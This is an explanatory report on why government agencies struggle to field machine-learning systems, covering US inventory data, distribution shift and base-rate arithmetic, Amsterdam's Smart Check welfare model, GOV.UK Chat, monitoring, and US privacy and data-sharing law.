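# Machine learning in government agencies: the constraints on putting it into use

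## Government data, machine-learning components and the people who field them

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples rather than written rules. A programmer gives a learning algorithm a set of past cases, and the algorithm adjusts a model until its outputs fit them. Government agencies use such models to flag doubtful payments, read forms, match faces at borders and forecast floods. Agencies also have plenty of examples to train models on. Tax authorities hold returns and employers' wage reports. Benefit agencies hold claims, payment histories and medical evidence, and public health services hold patient records and scans. Statistical offices keep census answers, and border agencies keep photographs, fingerprints and travel records. Weather services, space agencies and armed forces collect images and sensor readings.

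Some of these holdings cover nearly a whole population. The 2020 census counted about 331 million residents of the United States. The Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, receives more than 160 million individual income tax returns a year, and the Social Security Administration pays benefits such as pensions and disability payments to more than 70 million people a month. An overall total is harder to find. In September 2026 federal agencies were still working towards deadlines for a public inventory of their datasets, according to FedScoop's *A government data policy deadline is nearing* (2026).

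A machine-learning component is software whose behaviour comes from data and which supplies an output to a larger system. An ML-enabled system is a software system that relies on at least one such component to do its job. Fielding a component means putting it into operational use, with real data and real consequences, and keeping it working. Many agencies can build a promising model but get stuck when they try to field it.

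### One component, from raw data to daily use

Suppose a benefits agency receives 100,000 claims a month, 2,000 of them wrong, and has enough staff to check 1,000. The base rate, the share of all claims that are wrong, is 2%, so staff who picked 1,000 claims at random would expect to find 20 wrong ones. Suppose staff instead check the 1,000 claims that a model ranks as most likely to be wrong, and 300 of them are. The same staff now find fifteen times as many errors. The model's precision, the share of flagged cases that have the property being predicted, is 30%. Staff also put 700 people with correct claims through a check, and 1,700 wrong claims go unchecked.

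Machine learning is attractive to government agencies. *AI in Action* (Martorana, 2025), a summary by the then chief information officer of the US government, lists a tool that helps the Veterans Benefits Administration catch fraudulent changes to the bank details on benefit payments, and another that supports the Social Security officials who decide disability claims.

In *Component Mismatches Are a Critical Bottleneck to Fielding AI-Enabled Systems*, Lewis, Bellomo and Galyardt (2019) divide the work of getting a machine-learning model into use among a data scientist, a software engineer and operations staff, each with a separate workflow.

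The data scientist starts with raw data, in this case several years of past claims and the results of any checks. Much of the work is feature engineering, which means cleaning the records and turning them into quantities a model can use, such as the number of address changes in a year or the gap between the earnings a claimant declared and those an employer reported. The data scientist trains a model on part of the data, then adjusts the features and retrains until there are several adequate candidates. They then compare the candidates on separate test data, using a measure such as precision among the top 1,000 claims, and select the best as the trained model.

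To the software engineer, the trained model is one component of the agency's system for handling claims. One piece of software fetches each new claim and converts it to the model's input format. The model returns a score, and another piece of software uses it to place the claim in a queue for checking. The engineer tests the whole system until it passes, then hands it to operations staff.

The operators install the system on the agency's machines, keep it running and monitor it. They also maintain the databases and data feeds that supply it, which matters because a feed can change long after the data scientist has moved on to other work.

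At each handover, people have to make assumptions about parts that others made. A mismatch is a harmful wrong assumption that shared information would have prevented. Lewis and colleagues gave examples that apply easily to the claims model. The claims in the training data may differ from the ones now arriving, which makes the model less accurate. The data scientist may have tested on more powerful computers than the operators have, so the system runs too slowly. The engineer may be unable to repeat the data scientist's tests and so miss a fault. The operators' monitoring tools may show that the system is running but not that its rankings have got worse. The parts also change on different timetables, so assumptions that were true at launch can later become false.

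The 2019 paper, from the Software Engineering Institute, a US government-funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, names most of the obstacles that later writers discuss. It says that the fragility of machine-learning components and their algorithms severely limits fielding in the public sector, and that privacy, security and ethics are more prominent concerns there than in business. It also says that the three roles would probably sit in three different organisations, "especially in the public sector".

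Lewis and colleagues asserted all of this in 2019 without counting stalled projects, measuring any loss of accuracy or comparing an agency with a firm. They published a position and a study plan. They planned to collect examples of mismatch from practitioners, collect the attributes that people already use to describe models and data, map one onto the other, and go back to the practitioners with a target of 90% agreement. An interview study of mismatches came later. The 2019 claims may well be right, but each needs evidence from another source.

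### How many uses there are, and how many are running

The US federal inventory of AI use cases is the nearest thing to a census of government machine learning. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that oversees agency management and spending, collects it every year. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) defines a use case as a specific scenario in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI to advance its work. The definition is broad enough to include a fraud model, a chatbot and a program that tags satellite images, and it covers each from early development until the year after the agency drops it.

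The inventory lists 3,611 uses for 2025, up from 710 for 2023. Only a small share of these resemble the claims model. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register rebuilt from OMB's file, shows 56 entries under benefits processing and 758 under science. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that 17 of the Social Security Administration's uses, about half of its list, support service delivery and benefits processing.

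Most of the uses on the list are not yet in daily operation. AI Analytics counted 1,479 in pre-deployment (development or purchase), 440 in pilots (limited trials), 1,040 deployed and 314 retired. The remaining 338 had no stage given. Nearly 60% of the uses with a known status were in pilot or earlier, or about 65% if retired uses are excluded.

Brookings took that figure as a sign of rapid growth, and it should not be read as a failure rate. A list that grows quickly will always hold many young projects, even if every one of them eventually goes live. To learn how many pilots are abandoned, someone would have to follow individual projects from year to year, which is difficult because several large agencies publish no lasting identifier for their entries. Research projects also make the figure harder to interpret. NASA, with 425 entries, told FedScoop that most of its AI systems remain in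 research or discovery because the safety standards for human spaceflight are so strict.

Brookings put the growth in reported federal AI uses from 2024 to 2025 at 69%, while Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* put it at 105%. They started from different totals for 2024, because OMB first published that year's inventory before every agency had reported. OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) listed 1,757 uses from 37 agencies on 17 December, and OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) listed 2,133 from 41 agencies by 23 January. The Departments of Justice (240 uses), Transportation (66) and Education (54) and the National Credit Union Administration (16) reported late and account for all 376 additional uses. The 69% figure is better because it compares the fuller list for each year.

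The 69% increase in disclosed AI use overstates the growth in actual use. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the jump came from changed reporting, with no major change in what the agency was doing (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). Without NASA in either year, the rise is about 51%, and some of that is probably also due to better reporting.

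The inventory omits many government uses of AI. The Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies and national security systems at other agencies are exempt. Defense officials reported 378 uses as of February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Basic and applied research is mostly exempt unless it aims to produce a tool for the agency's own use. Agencies declare everyday commercial uses, such as drafting text, generating code or transcribing meetings, only collectively. They may also withhold an entry from the public where the law allows it, but OMB does not let them do so to avoid embarrassment. The inventory also does not cover AI deployed inside agencies by the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting body that the Trump administration launched in 2025.

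The inventory's entries are inconsistent. Brookings found that some agencies had listed general statistical software such as R or Stata as an AI use, sometimes more than once, while others with the same software had left it out. Two offices in the Department of Justice gave different risk ratings to what appears to be the same tool for predicting whether prisoners will reoffend. Information on safeguards is missing for most of the deployed uses in the highest risk class. The inventory is good enough to show that agencies are trying many uses of AI and that a minority of these are in operation, but it can't show why the rest are not.

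### What agencies say holds them back

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gathered the views of officials at 12 agencies on generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request. Eleven of those agencies together reported 282 uses of it in 2024, up from 32 in 2023. The table gives the number of agencies that raised each difficulty.

| Difficulty with generative AI | Agencies, of 12 |
|---|---|
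| Existing federal policy, for example on privacy, cybersecurity and purchasing | 10 |
| Access to computing and other technical resources | 8 |
| Funding | 7 |
| Hiring and training staff | 6 |
| Keeping rules on appropriate use up to date | 6 |
| Biased or false outputs | 5 |
| Data security requirements that may prevent some research | 5 |
| Delays from the security authorisation of cloud services | 3 |

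Officials at Veterans Affairs said that privacy policy can stop them sharing information with other agencies, including information about the risks of generative AI. Defense officials worried that a model could combine unclassified facts from its training data into a classified output. The cloud delays came from FedRAMP, the programme that assesses the security of cloud services for reuse across federal agencies.

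These are officials' opinions, and GAO chose agencies that had already disclosed generative AI projects, so the sample excludes any agency that gave up before starting. The counts also don't measure how serious each problem is, and a problem that three agencies mention could take up more time than one that ten mention. A model that ranks claims also differs from a chatbot. It can run on modest hardware, so the complaint about computing probably matters less for it, but the rules on privacy and security apply at least as strongly because it is designed to work on personal records.

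The answers support part of the 2019 paper's list, since they also include unreliable outputs, privacy and security. Responsibility split between organisations is not a separate category in the answers, but that may only be because they concern generative AI. More than half of the 12 agencies mainly buy it, and in those cases the people who built the model work for a supplier.

Money and staffing affect all the other constraints. Brookings examined more than 56,000 federal advertisements for technical jobs since 2016 and found that just under 3% mentioned AI skills. Agencies begin preparing a budget a year and a half before the fiscal year starts, so they have to guess the cost of tools that may not exist yet. Brookings also interviewed 11 current and former employees from eight agencies, who described a cautious culture in which pilots tended not to grow unless a senior manager explicitly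 gave them room. That is a small sample, but the point about managers seems plausible.

An agency that wanted to field the claims model would also face more specific constraints, in roughly the following order. The model may do well on test data but badly on live claims, because the claims have changed or because wrong ones are so rare that most flags are false alarms. The law may forbid the agency to train on records it already holds or to obtain records from another agency, which has led to interest in methods that train a model without moving the data. A security official must accept the system's risks before it goes live, and usually again after a major change. The data scientist, the engineer and the operator have to keep their assumptions consistent, often across organisational boundaries. If a supplier owns the model, the agency needs some control over what the supplier changes and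 when. The agency may also owe the people whose claims the system ranks an explanation, human review and a route of appeal, as well as testing of the system. Banks and insurers that score their customers face several of these problems too, so how much of the difficulty is specific to government is a separate question.

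## Why models that pass their tests fail in use

The data scientist's tests on past claims predict daily performance only if next year's claims resemble the ones in the test, and often they don't. A difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on is called a distribution shift. Lewis and colleagues counted it among their mismatches. How much accuracy a model loses depends on what has changed.

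### What can change after the test

A model that ranks claims estimates P(y | x), the probability that a claim is wrong given its inputs. Here x is everything the model receives about the claim, such as declared earnings and the number of address changes, and y is whether the claim is wrong or correct.

Sometimes only the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, while P(y | x) stays the same. For example, an agency might introduce an online form and start to receive many more claims from self-employed people. The model's estimates for this group are based on the few examples in its training data, but it works as before for everyone else.

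The base rate can change too. Suppose a new identity check stops many fraudulent claims before they reach the queue, and the fraud that still gets through looks much like the old fraud. In symbols, P(y) falls and P(x | y) does not change. The model still ranks claims sensibly, but its scores are now too high, and a larger share of the claims it flags are honest.

A change in P(y | x) itself, the link between inputs and outcomes, is usually the most damaging. Suppose a benefit is open to people who earn up to £1,000 a month, and parliament raises the limit to £1,200 in April. A claim with declared earnings of £1,100 is ineligible in March but eligible in April, although its inputs are exactly the same. A model trained on old cases between the two limits learns the repealed rule, and adding more old cases doesn't help. Changes in fraud methods also alter this link, but unlike a new law, they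 come without notice.

These changes tend to happen together. A recession brings in people who have never claimed before, changes the share of claims that are wrong, and may prompt emergency rules.

### Rare fraud and false alarms

Even when the data do not shift, the share of a model's flags that are false depends on the base rate. Suppose 1% of 1,000,000 claims are fraudulent, and a model catches 90% of the fraud but wrongly flags 5% of the honest claims. It flags 9,000 of the 10,000 fraudulent claims and 49,500 of the 990,000 honest ones, so its precision is 9,000 out of 58,500, or 15.4%. If fraud falls to 0.5%, the same model flags 4,500 fraudulent claims and 49,750 honest ones, and its precision drops to 8.3%.

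In general, with a base rate b, a share r of fraud caught and a share f of honest claims wrongly flagged:

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

When fraud is rare, 1 − b is close to 1, so precision depends mainly on how b compares with f. In the example, f is five times b, so most flags would be false even if the model caught every fraudulent claim. For half the flags to be right at a base rate of 1%, the model could flag only about 0.9% of honest claims.

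A test can easily hide this. If the data scientist builds the test set from past investigations and half of those cases turned out to be fraud, the same model has a precision of 94.7% on the test. Overall accuracy also misleads, because the model gets about 95% of the million claims right, while a program that never flagged anything would get 99% right without catching any fraud.

Whether a precision of 15.4% is good enough depends on what the agency does with a flagged claim. If a clerk rechecks the form, the 49,500 false alarms take up staff time, but if the agency stops payment or accuses the claimant, it does so wrongly 49,500 times.

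Falling precision is also hard to interpret. In the last column below, fraud stays at 1%, but people have found ways around the model, so it catches only 45% of the fraud.

| | Fraud at 1% | Fraud at 0.5% | Fraud at 1%, model catches 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 10,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 9,000 | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Honest claims flagged | 49,500 | 49,750 | 49,500 |
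| Precision | 15.4% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Fraudulent claims missed | 1,000 | 500 | 5,500 |

Staff who check only the flagged claims would see almost the same results in the last two columns, even though fraud has halved in one and the agency misses more than half of the fraud in the other.

### Cases that nobody checked

An agency usually learns the truth only about the cases it investigated, a problem statisticians call selective labels. When a caseworker sends a suspicious application to an investigator, the file records whether the investigator found an error. For all other applications, the file records only that the agency paid.

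If a data scientist leaves out the unchecked cases, the model trains on an unrepresentative group, the people somebody already suspected. If they treat unchecked cases as correct, the model learns from every error that staff overlooked as if it were a good claim. Suppose two districts each send in 10,000 claims, of which 2% are wrong. Staff check 2,000 randomly chosen claims in the first district and find 40 errors, but check only 200 in the second and find 4. A model that treats unchecked claims as correct would learn that the first district is ten times as prone to error, although both have the same error rate. If the agency then uses the model to choose whom to check, the next round of training data will repeat the pattern.

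The test set usually has the same gap, so the model can pass. The remedy is to check a random sample of cases, including some that the model did not flag. With fraud at 0.5% in the table, a random sample of 2,000 unflagged claims should contain about one fraudulent claim, compared with about twelve in the last column. The count shows which of the two situations the agency is in, but nearly all of the 2,000 checks fall on people who have done nothing wrong, and they take staff time that could go to suspicious claims.

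### Records made for paying people, on old computers

Even the labels that exist come from files that staff keep in order to pay people. A caseworker who correctly replaces an old address with a new one also erases history that a model might need. A code for "closed" may cover claimants who found work, died or didn't answer a letter. If staff correct a claim in June and the system stores the correction under the original date in March, a model trained on the file learns from information that no new claim will contain, so it does very well in tests and badly in use.

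Old computer systems, which the British usually call legacy systems, make such problems harder to repair. The term covers outdated technology that is costly or risky to maintain. A ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2025) estimated that legacy systems made up 28% of systems in central government departments in 2024, up from 26% a year earlier. *Government services* (2025), by the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who examine public spending, says they are about a third of the government's technology but account for almost half its cost. The Stack's *UK gov's AI ambitions at odds with creaking legacy kit* reported from an earlier inquiry by the same committee that 21 of the 72 legacy systems the government ranked as its highest risks still had no money for repairs in March 2025.

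The 28% is a rough figure. At a hearing published by UK Parliament, a committee chair said the government's own review put the legacy share between 10% and 60%. The 28% was still the latest figure available in February 2026, when another minister applied it to the whole public sector in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). Three months later the technology department's top official told MPs that the 2024 data were incomplete and that nobody had updated them. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026), which summarises that correspondence, also reports that the department's severity scores did not reliably show where staff waste most time working around old systems. The think tank Re:State found that around 15% of public bodies could not accurately describe their own old technology, according to City AM's *Taxpayers on the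 hook over ‘dangerously outdated’ government IT systems*, though a data-centre company supported that research. By October 2026 the government had promised to produce an action plan for setting up a taskforce by the end of the year, according to UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026).

The Public Accounts Committee concluded that old systems and poor data remain a major barrier to AI. It drew on evidence from officials, and none of the figures measure how many models failed for this reason or how much accuracy they lost. The committee also reported that getting cost data out of old systems often takes manual work, which has to be repeated for each snapshot. An agency could therefore train and test a model on a snapshot of past claims, but lack the reliable daily feed it needs to score new claims every morning.

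In a pilot at Britain's environment department, AI tools for repairing old code did nine months of work in four weeks, according to a letter summarised in Beyond the Vote. Faster repairs would help with data feeds and formats, but they can't recover data that has been overwritten, such as an address replaced in 2015.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's experiment with a welfare model shows several of these problems at once and is unusually well documented. The city gave its code to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, and ran Lighthouse's tests on real applicants' data that it could not lawfully share. Much of the information about what happened inside the project comes from interviews in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

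When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and sends doubtful applications to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworker's job of choosing which applications to investigate. The city wanted to investigate fewer applications and find errors in a larger share of them, and it projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

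The model was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each input so that staff can see what raised a score. It used 15 inputs, including past benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postal codes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went for further investigation.

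The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, so the labels covered only people who had been investigated. Investigators had marked more than half of the training cases as "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of the welfare population. The city also conceded that the label was open to interpretation.

The city chose to measure fairness by the share of everyone in a group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse calculated that measure and three others for the original model.

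| Measure, original model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on every line except the last, where a flag on a Dutch applicant is more likely to be wrong. This is because the two groups have different base rates. Working back from the percentages, about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data were labelled "investigation-worthy", against 47% of the Dutch. When base rates differ like this, an imperfect model can't produce equal results for both groups on all of these measures. The labels may also reflect past prejudice, which no choice of measure can correct.

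The city then tried the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few agencies do, and found that these more often affected women and Dutch nationals.

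To correct the model, the team reweighted the training data, changing how much each case influenced the model during training. Among investigation-worthy cases, it gave non-Western applicants less weight and Western applicants more, and it did the reverse among the remaining cases. This weakened whatever link the model had found between the label and inputs correlated with nationality. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared on the data the city already had, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The gap between parents and other applicants grew, but the city had not checked for that.

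A live pilot followed in mid-2023. It ran from April to July according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model scored nearly 1,600 real applications. An enforcement officer checked each flag, a colleague did any investigation and a third employee made the decision. The Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse found that the model had fully replaced the old selection process, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications.

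The city had wanted fewer investigations but got more, and the chance that an investigation would find a problem barely changed. The bias had also reversed, and the model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

The extra investigations are the easier part to explain. Lighthouse attributed them to a threshold that was too low for a population with far fewer doubtful applications than the training data. A simple calculation supports its view that a higher threshold would have fixed this fault. If the scores were accurate probabilities for data in which half the cases deserved investigation, and the true rate among applicants was 7%, an application that scored 0.56 would have only about a 9% chance of deserving investigation. The city would have had to raise the threshold to about 0.94 to keep the original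 meaning of 0.56. These figures are rough because the 7% is only the rate at which caseworkers flagged applications.

Nobody has fully explained the reversed bias. The team had tuned its correction to one set of applicants and checked it on old data, so a different mix of applicants in 2023 could have made the correction overshoot. Chance may also have contributed. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A 22% gap would then mean 80 men and 98 women were wrongly flagged, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 15% of the time. If the model had wrongly flagged 30% of the men, the figures would be 240 and 293, a gap that chance would rarely produce.

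The project's manager, Paul de Koning, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. He and others wanted to test it for about another year. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said it would have been very hard to justify continuing with a model that had shown "enormous bias". The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for a review by the consultancy Deloitte. It went back to selection by caseworkers, although it had measured bias in their selections too and had not corrected it. The model's entry in the Algorithm Register, last edited in September 2025, gives its status as "out of use" but still lists better selection and more equal treatment among its advantages.

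Stopping was defensible because a wrong flag could harm someone. The city made a weaker decision earlier, when it used the corrected model on live applications without first testing it, as it had tested the original, on a fresh batch where the results had no consequences.

### Language models that answer the public

A language model that answers questions has no threshold to raise. It builds sentences out of likely words, and a likely sentence can contain a deadline or a payment rate that doesn't exist. Its answers also depend on how people phrase their questions. Someone who asks for "help with rent" and someone who asks about "the housing element of Universal Credit", Britain's main working-age benefit, may need the same answer but get different ones. If staff wrote the test questions in official vocabulary, the public's different wording is also a distribution shift.

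*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) tests models on British government information, using 22,066 questions and answers based on text from GOV.UK, the government's website. The Open Data Institute, a non-profit research body, and its collaborators put the questions to leading models. According to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, popular models could not give reliable information about health, taxes and benefits. The questions were synthetic, so they may be tidier than the ones people really ask, and models could do worse in real use. But the benchmark is meant to measure how accurately models recall government information, and an agency's model might do better if it can look things up.

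*Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes the British government's assistant as retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches official guidance for passages close in meaning to the question, then passes them to a language model, which uses them to write an answer. This makes the model less likely to invent things, but the answer can still be wrong. The search may return guidance for the wrong country or the wrong benefit, particularly if the question is vague. The model may add a condition that the passage doesn't contain. And if the guidance is out of date, the answer will be too.

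Finding such errors takes human work. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026) reports that for the web pilot the team scored 1,084 pairs of questions and answers by hand, watched 99 people attempt timed tasks, had 15 people keep diaries for a week and analysed 576 surveys. For a later study in the GOV.UK app, the team reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions.

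Even if reviewers found no false answers among 1,338, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.22% at the usual 95% confidence level, or about 2,200 false answers in every million. Rare circumstances, such as those of a bereaved parent who works abroad, might come up once in a sample of that size or never. The results also apply only to the version tested. GOV.UK Chat has changed a great deal since July 2023, when the team built the first prototype with off-the-shelf development tools that it has since replaced.

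### Monitoring and retraining

An agency can deal with most of these failures if it notices them, and the cheapest thing to watch is the inputs. Staff divide each input into bands and compare the share of cases in each band now with the share in the training data. A common measure is the population stability index, which comes from credit scoring:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the share of training cases in band i and aᵢ is the share of current cases. If self-employed people rise from 10% of claimants to 20%, the index is 0.08. By the usual rule of thumb, anything below 0.1 counts as little change, so this increase would not be flagged even though the group's share has doubled. Someone who knows the benefit has to decide which changes matter.

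Staff can also track the share of cases that the model flags without knowing the outcomes. In Amsterdam, that share alone was enough to show that the model was not doing what the city wanted. But neither check can detect a change in how inputs relate to outcomes. If parliament changes an earnings limit, the same people may go on claiming with the same earnings, and the model will give them the same scores. To detect the error, the agency needs true outcomes for flagged cases and for a random sample of the others. Those outcomes may take months to arrive, so the agency always measures how well the model worked some time ago. Results for small groups take longer because the agency has to collect enough cases to tell bias from chance.

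For a language model, the equivalent is a fixed set of questions that staff rerun whenever the model, the search software or the guidance changes. They can word each question in several ways and count how often the answers disagree. Policy staff have to keep the correct answers up to date, or the model will score well for repeating last year's rules. A supplier may also change the underlying model, so the agency needs to know when that happens to rerun the test.

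The remedy depends on the cause. If only the base rate has moved, a new threshold may be enough, and a data scientist can calculate one in an afternoon. If new kinds of claimant have appeared, the agency has to investigate some of their claims before it can retrain the model on them. After a change in the law, the agency at first has no cases decided under the new rules to retrain the model on. Until it does, it can write the new limit into the software around the model as an ordinary rule, or stop using the model for the affected claims.

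Retraining has its own risks. If the new training data contain only cases that the old model flagged, the new model will have the same blind spots. The agency also has to repeat its fairness tests, because a correction for one group can harm another, as happened to parents in Amsterdam. To tell whether the new model is better, the agency needs the old data, the code and the exact division between training and test cases. Amsterdam could not reproduce that division when it reran its analysis for Lighthouse Reports.

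All this requires an agency to pay data scientists and investigators for as long as the model runs. The agency also needs a way to work without the model. Amsterdam could switch Smart Check off because it still had caseworkers who could take over the selection again. An agency that cuts those posts to pay for the model loses that option.

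## Legal limits on using data an agency already holds

Even an agency with enough funding needs legal permission to train a model on its records. Someone who gives a benefits office a new address does so to keep receiving payments, and has not agreed to let the agency train a model on that information. Most privacy laws therefore include some form of purpose limitation, which means that an organisation may not freely use data collected for one purpose for another. US law spreads this rule across several statutes. Some cover almost any federal record about a person, while others cover only tax returns or census answers, and an agency has to comply with every statute that applies.

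### Public notices and routine uses

The Privacy Act of 1974 is the broadest of these statutes. It governs how federal agencies store identifiable records, who may see them, and when the government may use or disclose them (Stuessy, 2023).

The Act protects a "system of records", which the text published by the Department of Justice defines as a group of records from which an agency retrieves information by a person's name, number or other identifier. Protection therefore depends on how staff retrieve the records. A file of claimants' letters that staff search only by date falls outside the definition, however private the letters are. A training set without names might also fall outside it, but the agency needs names or numbers to assemble the set, especially to join two sources.

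The agency must publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, for each system of records. The notice lists the kinds of people and data in the system and the "routine uses" for which the agency may disclose the records, and it explains how people can see and correct their records. An official who deliberately keeps a system without a notice commits a crime.

An agency's employees may use its records if they need them to do their jobs. Ranking claims for checking is close to what a benefits agency already does with its claim files, so its lawyers may well decide that the existing notice allows it to train a model on those files for that purpose. They would find it harder to justify using the same files to train a model that looks for immigration offences.

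Giving records to another agency is more difficult. By default, the agency needs each person's written consent, which is unworkable for a training set of several million claims. There are 13 exceptions, and the Association of Public Data Users (APDU) calls routine use the most flexible of them in *The “Routine Use” Exception in the Privacy Act of 1974* (2026). Under this exception, the new use must be compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. The agency writes the routine use itself, publishes it and gives the public 30 days to comment.

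People disagree about how much the Privacy Act limits agencies that share records under its exception for routine uses. On its page *The Privacy Act of 1974*, the privacy campaign group EPIC accuses agencies of using the exception to get around the limits on sharing. APDU answers that a published routine use also binds the agency, which can't go beyond its wording. Courts sometimes enforce the requirement that a routine use be "compatible" with the purpose for which the record was collected. In *Britt v. Naval Investigative Service* (1989), a federal appeals court required "some meaningful degree of convergence" between that purpose and the reason for disclosure. The Act is probably better at stopping casual reuse than at stopping an agency that plans ahead and drafts a broad notice.

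### Matching agreements

In 1988 Congress added rules for computer matching, in which agencies compare their files to find, for example, people who claim unemployment benefits while drawing a salary. The definition in the Department of the Interior's copy of the Act covers comparisons of two federal systems of records, or of a federal system with records from outside the federal government. The rules apply mainly to comparisons made to check eligibility for federal benefits or to recover money.

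The two agencies must sign a written agreement. It sets out the purpose and legal authority, the records they will compare, the savings they expect, how they will keep the data secure and when they will destroy it. Each agency's data integrity board, a committee of senior officials, must approve the agreement. The agencies then send it to Congress and wait at least 30 days. The agreement lasts up to 18 months, and the boards can extend it once for up to a year.

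After a match, an agency generally may not stop or cut someone's benefit just because two files disagree. Staff must first verify the information independently, tell the person what they found and allow time to contest it, usually 30 days. For a model with a precision of 15%, like the one in the earlier example, these steps would protect the 85% of flagged people who were flagged wrongly from losing money straight away.

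It is less clear whether training a model counts as matching. The Act exempts research and statistical projects as long as nobody uses "the specific data" to make decisions about specific people. A data scientist who joins two files, removes the names and looks for patterns could claim that exemption, but the agency wants those patterns to decide whom to check next year. The 1988 wording doesn't address software that learns from one person's record and then affects the treatment of another. An agency that also plans to score new claims with linked data will need an agreement for the scoring anyway, so it is safer to get one before training.

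### Tax and census records

A routine use is not enough to permit the disclosure of tax records. Section 6103 of the tax code makes returns, and nearly everything the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) learns in handling them, confidential unless the code itself contains an exception. Congress imposed these limits after the Watergate scandal exposed abuses of tax information under President Nixon (Raymond, 2026, *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*).

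Each exception specifies who may receive the information and for what purpose. One lets agencies that run certain benefit programmes obtain data on earnings, interest and other income, but only what they need to decide who is eligible and for how much. Recipients must meet the IRS's security standards. An employee who deliberately discloses tax information without authority can go to prison for up to five years.

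Census answers are off limits to other agencies altogether. Under Title 13 of the US Code, the Census Bureau may use them only for statistics, may not publish anything that identifies a person, and may show individual answers only to people who have sworn to keep them secret. The bureau can obtain tax and benefit records to improve its statistics, but it can't give the IRS a named person's answers to help it find undeclared income. The National Archives opens each census to the public after 72 years.

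A benefits agency can't train a fraud model on individual answers to the 2020 census. The Census Bureau itself could train a model on them to sort written job descriptions into occupations, because that serves a statistical purpose. This restriction is practical as well as moral, because many people would lie or not reply if they thought their answers could reach the tax office or the police.

### Asking people for new information

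A federal agency that lacks the data it needs can ask the public for it. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which is meant to spare people needless forms, the agency normally needs approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to ask ten or more people the same questions, even if answering is voluntary.

The agency publishes its plan and takes comments for 60 days. It then sends the final version to OMB, which has up to 60 days to decide, and publishes a second notice inviting comments for another 30 days during OMB's review. These steps can take about four months. With drafting and internal review, approval to collect user feedback can take six to nine months. Britain's GOV.UK Chat team surveyed users of its web pilot. A US agency would need OMB's approval to do the same, and might have replaced the version it wanted to ask about before approval came.

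The Paperwork Reduction Act doesn't apply when an agency reuses records it already has, so it seldom prevents anyone from training a model. It does slow down finding out whether the model's output is useful to the public. An agency can speed this up by getting advance approval for a general type of voluntary feedback, after which OMB can clear each short survey within days.

### One request, approval by approval

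Suppose the benefits agency from the first section, which receives 100,000 claims a month, wants to add IRS data on earnings and interest to its fraud model. The agency's data scientist asks for three years of linked records. The table traces this request.

| Stage | Who decides | What they have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the agency's own claims | Its lawyers and privacy officials | Whether the published notice covers training, or needs a change and 30 days of comments |
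| Release of tax data | Lawyers at both agencies | Whether an exception in section 6103 covers training |
| Matching agreement | Both data integrity boards | Purpose, records, expected savings, security and date of destruction |
| Outside scrutiny | Congress, OMB and the public | Objections, over at least 30 days |
| Privacy impact assessment | The benefits agency | How the new system will collect, store and share personal data |
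| Custody of tax data | The IRS | Whether the agency's computers and staff meet its standards |
| Survey of claimants, if the agency wants one | OMB | Whether the questions are worth people's time |
| Action on a flagged claim | Caseworkers | Whether independent evidence confirms the error, and what the claimant says about it |

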